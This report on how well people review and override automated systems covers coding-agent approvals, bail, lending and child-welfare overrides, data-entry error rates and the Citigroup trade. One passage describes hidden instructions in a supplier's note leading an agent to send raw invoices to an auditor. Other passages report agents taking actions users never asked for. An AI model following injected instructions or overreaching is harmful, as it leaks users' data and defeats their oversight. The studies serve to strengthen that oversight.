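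In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it does not arise only because heavy users hear of more problems and face more requests.

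Anthropic measured detection directly in a coding study, hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers may have been careless because their own code wasn't at risk. But with a sample this large, the low refusal rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

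Two smaller studies found much better detection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40% of these. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, they let through 55% of the unsafe ones.

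| Study | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 60% | 6% |

People could reasonably disagree about some of the actions Yan counts as overreach. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but few would mind it. Without that action, the share of overreach that people let through falls from 40% to 32%.

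### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when evidence against it is available. Sele and Chugunova's experiment isolates this bias unusually well because the model's recommendations were almost identical to those from other people, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. The students still adjusted the model's recommendations less often than those from people. In the coding study, one participant said that when the supplied tests and the automatic check both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

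Anchoring is the pull of a number that a person sees before forming their own estimate. Someone who thinks an applicant can afford €10,000, but first sees the system propose €20,000, may settle on €17,000. Anchoring can happen whatever the source of the number, whereas automation bias is specific to machines. The ETH students made small adjustments to the worst recommendations, whether these came from the model or from people. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a lack of evidence for a larger change, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

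Vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events, tends to fall when nothing goes wrong for a while. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Part of that drop could come from differences between testers, since those who clicked through fastest may also have reached the most requests. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall they did no better after a visible failure than before one, so this is only a hint that one success is enough to make a reviewer less vigilant.

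Even an ideal reviewer misses most errors when errors are rare and a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, but with permission requests a miss is much worse. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and allowing it does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal, the reviewer should refuse whenever the evidence even slightly favours danger. Testers who catch 5% of obviously dangerous commands fall far short of that standard.

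Time and volume limit what even a motivated reviewer can catch. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time went into the repair itself. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code that agents produce. The volunteers who did best in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33 seconds per request. At that pace, reviewing 200 requests in a session would take the user nearly two hours.

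People facing that many requests may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a decision (some reports involved both). One prompt asked for permission to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

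### When reviewers do catch errors

Reviewers do better when they know something the machine does not, and with AI agents this is often what the user wanted. Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. Rejecting a plan does not prove that it was wrong, since the user may have changed their mind. But users are well placed to judge whether a plan matches the job they meant, whereas reviewing a shell command requires them to judge whether code is safe. The surveyed developers likewise said they step in mainly because the agent has misunderstood the task (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

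More skilled programmers also caught more mistakes in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Prior experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from suspecting that the tasks contained hidden defects.

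A better approval prompt can give reviewers information they lack. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

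The researchers gave separate groups of 20 people increasing amounts of information. With the ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 33%. A fourth version linked the facts in the log into a statement of what the action would do, for example that the file came from raw invoices and would now go to the auditor, and people approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, and the final drop from 33% to 24% is small enough to be chance.

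The approval rate for safe requests fell at the same time, from 92% to 86%, which may also be due to chance. If both changes are real, these reviewers became more suspicious and better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the gap between the two curves grew from about 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations.

Whether the better prompt lowers losses depends on how common unsafe requests are. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, and people refused safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as in the experiment, then out of 10,000 requests, people using the better prompt would stop 76 of the 100 unsafe ones, up from 45. They would also refuse about 1,400 safe requests, up from 825. That is about 19 more needless refusals for each additional unsafe action stopped, and people would spend roughly twice as long reading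 every request. This would be worthwhile if the unsafe action would send customer records to a stranger, but not if it would only misfile an email.

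## Do overrides make decisions better or worse?

Field studies of professionals who can overrule a system give mixed results. Bail judges and retail merchants did worse on average when they overrode the system, while child-welfare workers corrected many of a faulty tool's mistakes. Much of the difference comes from what information people had that the system lacked, and from what they were rewarded for.

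### The selection problem

In the coding experiment, researchers planted the defects, so they knew which results were wrong. A lender cannot check its refusals this way, because refused applicants have no repayment record. Likewise, a judge who jails a defendant cannot observe whether that person would have missed a court date if released. This is called the selection problem, because the records contain outcomes only for the decision someone made.

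*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), explains that judges also react to things the risk score leaves out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Detained people may therefore differ from released people with the same score, so we can't assume that they would have behaved the same way if released. That would treat the judge's extra information as worthless, which is the point in dispute.

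Some courts assign each case to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Comparing their results can help estimate how often detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Suppose strict judges release 80 of every 100 defendants with low risk scores, and 12% of those released miss court or are arrested again. More lenient judges release 90, and the rate is 14%. If the rate keeps rising along the same line, it would reach 16% for a judge who released everyone, or 16 of the 100 defendants. On average, 9.6 of those 16 are among the 80 the strict judges release, which leaves 6.4 among the 20 they detain. The estimated rate for the detained defendants is therefore 32%, far above the 12% found by assuming they would behave like those released.

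Researchers also need to know what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. A judge who passes a long sentence to punish a serious crime has not necessarily misjudged the risk of reoffending. Bail decisions are easier to study where the law lets judges consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime.

### Bail and parole

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applies this method to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

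The researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Otherwise, a judge who detained more people could look skilled just because fewer risky defendants were free to miss court or be arrested again. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

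These shares depend heavily on the near-random assignment of judges. If the researchers had ignored it and made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The results held up when they extended the line in other ways or counted only some types of misconduct. But the estimates for most individual judges are too imprecise to show whether they belong to the successful 10%.

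By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that US courts use for bail, in which neither type of error changed significantly when judges saw the score. Those judges followed its advice 70% of the time. The trial had 1,891 cases, but according to Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, the published evaluation covers only one judge. The trial also tested the effect of showing a judge the score, not whether the judge's overrides help.

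A later analysis comes closer to answering that question by comparing the score's recommendations with decisions made without it. The recommendations produced more errors, apparently because they called for cash bail too readily. A judge who always followed this tool might therefore have done worse than one who ignored it. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, would have made better decisions by following theirs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

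Parole overrides raise a further difficulty because they can change how the person behaves. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied officers in Georgia who could choose stricter or lighter supervision than a risk score recommended. In 8,352 cases near the thresholds between supervision levels, officers chose stricter supervision in 15% and lighter in 11%. The study used random assignment of officers and found that stricter overrides reduced reoffending, while lighter ones had no significant effect.

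Closer supervision might have helped anyone who received it, so the drop in reoffending does not prove that officers picked the right people. The overrides to lighter supervision may be better evidence of good judgement. They saved officers' time without a detectable rise in arrests, although a small rise could have been missed.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The clearest case for overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores the risk in each report from 1 to 20. Staff use the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to send an investigator. For some reports, database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen showed a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct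 scores, which gave them real machine errors to study.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent investigators to almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these choices, as they accepted more than half of the under-scored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. In the most serious cases, staff ordered investigations about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right.

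Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool flagged a report if it scored the child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. They still closed 34% of flagged reports and 43% of those flagged by mistake, but the other 57% of mistaken flags led to an investigation. In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found slight automation bias in the cases that needed approval. When scores were below 18, staff showed little sign of recognising inflated ones.

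The recalculated score is a better prediction, but it is still only a prediction, so disagreeing with it is not always a mistake. Most of the errors were also mild. Staff could catch them partly because they still had the correct family history in the county's records and had learned to read those records before the tool arrived. A reviewer who saw only the score could not have caught them.

Grimon and Mills measured harm to children more directly. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, teams of social workers could consult a risk score for some reported families but not others, and were free to ignore it. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could consult the score, although the teams ordered no more investigations overall. Hospital records help with the selection problem because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated the family.

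The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than people using it. One reason may be that the score predicted whether a child would enter foster care, while a social worker could also consider whether a visit would help.

Professionals sometimes give a score little weight. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) concluded from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) showed college admissions officers a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random for each of 19,545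 applications. The models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. Officers like these pass on few of a model's arbitrary errors, but they may also gain little from the model when it is right.

### Merchants, forecasters and lenders

Businesses can often measure how overrides affect profit. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested overrides at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely explanation is that past sales are a poor guide to a growing product's future sales, so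 a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more.

Sales forecasts largely avoid the selection problem, because researchers can compare both the computer's forecast and the adjusted one with actual sales. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. This is probably because planners who make a large change know of a specific reason for it, such as a promotion or a new customer, whereas they may add 3% only because the number looks low. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that forecasters were too optimistic.

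Another way round the selection problem is to randomise who can override. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit and receive a machine-generated credit limit for each customer. Half of the companies, chosen at random, got a slider for raising or lowering the limit. The researchers compared whole portfolios, so they did not need to know how each refused customer would have behaved.

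Companies with the slider departed further from the recommended limits and had better credit performance overall. The improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque customers, which had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For customers that several lenders competed for, the slider led to worse credit risk but more future sales. Companies may have made some of those overrides deliberately, accepting more risk to win business, and a study that measured only late payments would count them as mistakes.

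Loan officers at a Chinese online lender had much more freedom. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied small-business loans the lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and an officer made the final decision after a meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans. Officers also offered more generous terms than the AI recommended.

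| | AI's recommended terms | Loan officers' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan amount | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit per loan | CNY 13,377 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

Officers increased profit on 52% of loans, but their average effect was a loss of about 0.5% of the amount lent. A small number of very bad results pulled the average down. Even after the researchers trimmed the extremes, the worst result was a loss of 27%, and the best was a gain of 11%.

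The profit estimate for the AI depends on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues scaled each borrower's actual repayments to the loan size and interest rate the AI had proposed, as if the borrower would have accepted those terms and repaid in the same way. They did this even where the AI had advised against lending. The comparison is therefore better evidence about loan terms than about whether officers were right to overrule refusals. It also omits every applicant the officers turned down.

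In hiring, managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary of Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018). Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a similar pattern among loan evaluators in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). In Lu's field experiment, a few well-chosen corrections improved decisions, but frequent disagreement made them worse. Evaluators who could see the model's main reasons did not override much more often, but they chose better cases to override, often ones where the reasons seemed to contradict each other. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones.

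### Dismissed medication warnings

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, duplicate drugs, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and clinicians dismiss many of these warnings. A doctor can reasonably dismiss an allergy warning if the patient has taken the drug for years without a reaction. It is much harder to justify dismissing a warning that a dose is too high for someone with failing kidneys.

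Karen Nanji and colleagues studied whether overrides were appropriate in outpatient prescribing in 2014. Clinicians had overridden about 53% of roughly 157,000 warnings. The researchers read patients' records for a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. They judged 92% of overrides appropriate for allergy warnings, but only 12% for recommendations about kidney function.

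By reading the records, reviewers can identify unjustified dismissals without waiting for patients to come to harm, and can count them as errors even when no harm follows. This method relies on the reviewers' judgement and on complete notes. The results also suggest that a hospital could remove or narrow allergy warnings that doctors almost always have good reason to dismiss and make the kidney warnings harder to skip, whereas lowering the overall dismissal rate would do neither.

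### What separates good overriders from bad ones

Good and bad overriders can look alike in the usual statistics. In the bail study, judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, for similar defendants and at similar risk scores. They had served about as long, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their use of information that the algorithm lacked distinguished them from the other judges.

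The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the warning signs that court staff had recorded. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the stronger judges did, and mental health, drug use and money as less important. This fits the warning from Meehl's research that people see too many exceptions.

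Similarly, Chen and colleagues found better results when loan officers wrote longer comments or recorded specific facts, such as details about a borrower's suppliers or a relative's willingness to help with repayments. This does not prove that writing things down improves a decision, since officers may write more when they have learned more.

A complicated case is a good candidate for an override only if the person has something to add. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting, with 6.8% lower default rates. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on complex ones. In Grimon and Mills's trial, by contrast, combining people and a score helped mostly with complex reports. The social workers had details of the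 current allegation that the score did not use, and they discussed each case as a group.

Incentives also affect overrides. The Chinese loan officers did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower, when they lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. In July 2024 the lender began to count defaults explicitly in their evaluations. After that, most of these problems did less damage, and the officers' extra information became more valuable. But complex cases and fatigue did more harm than before, perhaps because the new policy required more thought. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation in results than the incentive problems or the extra information did.

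Outside pressure can change how often people override without making them better at it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that before competitive elections, judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The effect disappeared soon after the elections, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results suggest that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant reoffends. An organisation that blames staff for overrides that go wrong, but not for following bad advice, gives them the same incentive to follow recommendations.

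People also need to find out when they were wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which members of the public, who learned immediately whether each guess was right, predicted reoffending relatively well. People in studies without such feedback were considerably less accurate. A loan officer waits months to see a default and gets no feedback on refusals, so experience on the job gives a distorted picture of how good the officer's judgment is.

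### How to set override authority

Since skill varies so much, an organisation might want to reserve overrides for the people who are good at them, but identifying those people takes a lot of data. If about half of an officer's overrides are right, it takes roughly 100 overrides with known outcomes to estimate the true share to within 10 percentage points. An officer who overrides once a week would need about two years to make that many.

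Until then, granting override authority by type of case is easier. The car-parts retailer could let merchants override the tool for growing products and require approval for overrides on mature ones. A lender could allow overrides for applicants with short credit histories or when an officer has a document that was not part of the model's input.

An organisation can also make overrides harder in one direction than the other. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only to close a high-risk report, because a missed case of abuse could be far worse than an unnecessary visit. As a result, some mistaken flags went unchallenged. Approval rules can discourage good overrides, as in the Polish job centres, where clerks feared having to defend their decisions.

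Limits on the size of overrides protect against rare large losses. For example, a lender could let an officer raise a recommended loan by up to 25% alone, require a second signature above that, and set a maximum of €50,000. The officer might be allowed to dismiss the warning at 25% (a soft block) but should not be able to override the maximum (a hard block). People can click through a soft block without reading it, as a Citigroup trader did with a series of warnings before a costly mistaken order in 2022. A monthly limit on the total also helps, because forty overrides of €5,000 expose the lender to as much loss as one of €200,000.

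Capping the size of overrides can also reduce profit. The Chinese officers contributed more profit on loans where they raised the amount further above the AI's figure, though this is partly because a larger loan earns more interest if the borrower repays. For forecasts, a minimum adjustment size may be as useful as a maximum. If small adjustments do harm on average, a company can reject any change below, say, 10% unless the planner gives a specific reason.

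A reason for an override is most useful if the officer records it before the outcome is known and in a form that others can check. A colleague can check "The applicant started a permanent job on Monday, contract attached" but not "good feeling about the client". Banks that track overridden cases, as the BIS rules require, can then group them by reason and stop allowing overrides for reasons that repeatedly lead to poor outcomes.

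Later review has the same selection problem. A lender can avoid it by letting the model's decision stand in a small random sample of overridden cases. Suppose officers turn 400 of the model's approvals into refusals in a year, and the lender grants 40 of those loans anyway, chosen at random. With the losses used earlier (€1,000 for a default, €400 for a wrongly refused loan), the refusals save money only if more than about 29% of these borrowers would have defaulted.

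If 10 of the 40 default, the rate is 25%, and the overrides appear to lose money. But with so few loans, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%, so the lender would need a larger sample before taking away the authority to override. It could keep the cost down by sampling only small loans, although the result might not hold for large ones. A court or a child-welfare agency could not ethically run such a test on people it believes to be dangerous or in danger, but it can assign cases to staff at random and compare the results of different staff members.

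## How much error do people introduce when they enter data or instructions?

Judges and loan officers override a system after it produces an output, but a clerk can introduce an error earlier by mistyping an applicant's income. The Basel categories place data-entry errors under execution, delivery and process management. Many measurements of these errors come from clinical research, where people get about 3 fields in 1,000 wrong when they type from a form and about 66 in 1,000 wrong when they have to find the values in a patient's records. A few data-entry errors cost millions, but most cost little.

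### Error rates per field, per character and per cell

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. It defines the error rate as the number of wrong values divided by the number of values inspected.

| Method | How it works | Errors per 10,000 fields, pooled | Lowest and highest reported |
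|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | A person reads a patient's record and picks out the values | 657 | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning | Software reads characters or marks on a paper form | 74 | 2 to 358 |
| Single entry | One person types the values from a structured form | 29 | 4 to 650 |
| Double entry | Two people type the values independently and a third settles any differences | 14 | 4 to 33 |

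A clerk who copies "€3,200" from a box on a form is doing single entry, but working out an applicant's income from six payslips and a bank statement is closer to abstraction, because the clerk has to decide, for example, whether a one-off bonus counts. A lender that assumed a 0.3% error rate for both tasks could badly underestimate the errors in the second.

These rates are rough. Only eight of the papers compared one method with another, and research teams with low error rates are probably more willing to publish them. The rules for counting errors can alone change a rate by a factor of two or more, since one team may count a date that is off by one day as an error and another may not.

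A low error rate per field can still leave errors in many files. If a loan application has 40 fields and errors are independent, single entry with a 0.29% error rate per field leaves at least one error in 11% of applications. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* shows that errors cluster in practice. At one of the study's four sites, 1.5% of values were wrong on first entry, affecting 44% of participants. At another, 0.03% of values were wrong, affecting 17% of participants.

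Other researchers have counted errors per character or per spreadsheet cell. In a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers who typed sentences online, Dhakal and colleagues found that a little over 1% of characters were still wrong after the volunteers had corrected their own typing. Powell and colleagues audited 50 working spreadsheets in 2009 and found errors in roughly 1% to 2% of formula cells. Both figures are hard to convert into a rate per field. At 1% per character, a five-digit number would be wrong about 5% of the time. Garza and colleagues found a far lower rate, probably because data clerks take more care over digits than volunteers take over sentences.

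### People compared with AI

AI makes about as many errors as a person, or fewer, on clean, well-structured documents. Zaidi, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a trained assistant and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, copy values from 20 eye-test reports (*Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?*). The assistant's first attempt was between 95.2% and 100% correct, depending on the type of report. GPT-4o was between 97.5% and 100% correct with one method and made no errors with another. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, a person was 98.0% accurate on 40 artificial patient letters, and the AI was at least 99.5% accurate.

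*FormBharo* (2026) tested AI models on spoken answers to forms in rural India. GPT-5.5 extracted 99.79% of the answers correctly from clean transcripts. Its 0.21% error rate is close to the 0.29% for a person typing from a form. The best models extracted 98.94% correctly from speech-recognition transcripts, which contain errors of their own.

Extracting data from written records is harder for both. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) asked three doctors and a medical student to fill in a research database from patients' records. Their entries were 68% accurate when they worked by hand and 89% accurate when they corrected an AI's answers. Correcting the AI's answers was also faster, with a median of 3.6 minutes per patient instead of 9.4.

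It is less clear whether the four people improved on the AI. On its own, the model averaged 69% across 12 items, but that average includes zeros for three items where it found no values. On the other nine it averaged 92%. The two tests also used different items, so their results cannot be compared directly.

People and AI also make different kinds of error. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), which used ultrasound reports, the person rarely misunderstood the medicine but often broke the data-entry rules. For example, they read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but did not split it across three fields. The AI did best on dates and numbers and worse on free text and categories. An average score can hide such differences between types of data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on bank cheques, one system scored 0.994 out of 1 for reading the amount but only 0.769 for the date.

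A single AI mistake can also affect many records. In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to transcribe two old directories of American doctors. The best methods agreed with a double-entered manual version on about 97% to 98% of records. Processing cost about €0.03 per page with one of the AI methods and €14.70 by hand, excluding engineering and review. But the directories list doctors under the name of their town, so software that misreads one heading puts every doctor listed under it in the wrong place.

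Dahl and colleagues caution that matching the manual version does not establish accuracy, because nobody knows the manual version's error rate. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, about 7.5% of routinely recorded data did not match the values that reviewers later found. Some errors that researchers attribute to AI may therefore be mistakes in the human data they compare it with.

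### The Citigroup trade of 2 May 2022

In the eye-test study, GPT-4o's errors included putting left-eye values in right-eye fields. On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader in Citigroup's London business also put the right number in the wrong field.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system let traders set the size of an order in either of two fields, one for its value in dollars and the other for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At roughly $7,700 per unit, this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks in 13 countries.

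The firm's two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined it a total of £61.6 million. They give different figures for the value of the orders that got past the first controls. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives $196 billion, the value of the orders that left the order system. The FCA's press summary gives $189 billion, the value that reached the trading algorithm after the next system rejected seven more orders. The figures below follow the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), which includes both.

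Before sending the order, the trader checked its size in only one field. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58 million, which looked right apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss, and the other 65 were hard blocks. A warning at the bottom was about the size of the whole basket, but it showed no amount because of the missing price. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the list. The hard blocks cancelled only the 58 orders they applied to. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

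The algorithm began selling in small slices, as designed, to spread the sale over the rest of the day. Within minutes a major European share index was down just over 4% from its previous close. A desk covering for colleagues on leave had received 284 alerts about oversized orders but did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trade was over.

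The trader found the mistake at 09:07. While checking a colleague's booking, they saw a large and growing bet against European shares where they had expected the opposite. They cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after it went out.

| What happened to the $444 billion | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
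| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| It was still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm sold it | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, not counting the fines. The trader used the wrong field, checked only one total, dismissed the warnings unread and accepted a final figure more than 3,000 times too large, and the covering desk did not pass on its alerts. But the system's design made some of these errors easier. It replaced a missing price with a plausible number, and it let the trader dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. The law firm Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, suggests that the warning window may even have trained traders to do this.

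The most serious design failure was the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock after a sharp price move, was too loose. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

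Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket. The trader who caused the loss also limited it, with a cancellation that stopped most of the rest.

### A wrong answer to a driverless car

An instruction can be as short as one word. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A driverless Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

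The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The car had been the first vehicle to stop, so the worker's answer turned a correct action into a violation.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the worker answered as they did. Investigators also cannot estimate how often remote workers make mistakes from a single wrong reply. They would need to know how many such questions workers answer and how many they answer correctly.

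Human replies are also unlikely to explain the wider problem of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The cars had done so in Austin before, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road-safety regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

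### Copying numbers into a risk model

Entry errors sometimes affect the figures managers use to control risk. JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, examined a new model for estimating how much the portfolio could lose. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand.

One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have used their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half what it should have been. This made the portfolio look less volatile, and therefore safer, than it was while losses were building up. The error did not place any trades, so the $6.2 billion loss is not a measure of its cost. A formula error like this recurs every time someone uses the spreadsheet, whereas a typing error usually affects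 one case.

### Range checks

A range check flags or rejects a value outside set limits, such as a monthly income above €100,000. It catches gross errors with little effort but misses plausible ones. If a clerk types €32,000 for an applicant who earns €3,200, the figure passes. A check that compares two fields can be stricter, for example by flagging an income that is ten times the payslip figure.

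Garza and colleagues expect programmed checks to work better than having a person review the entries, because studies of human inspection in other fields report error rates of 16% to 30%. Direct evidence is weaker, since teams that program such checks may have low error rates because they are more careful in general. Too many checks also produce too many warnings, as with the 711 warnings at Citigroup.

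A check on an order's value works only if the system has a price. Citigroup's trader saw a believable total because the system continued without one. A safer system would block the order until it could calculate the value.

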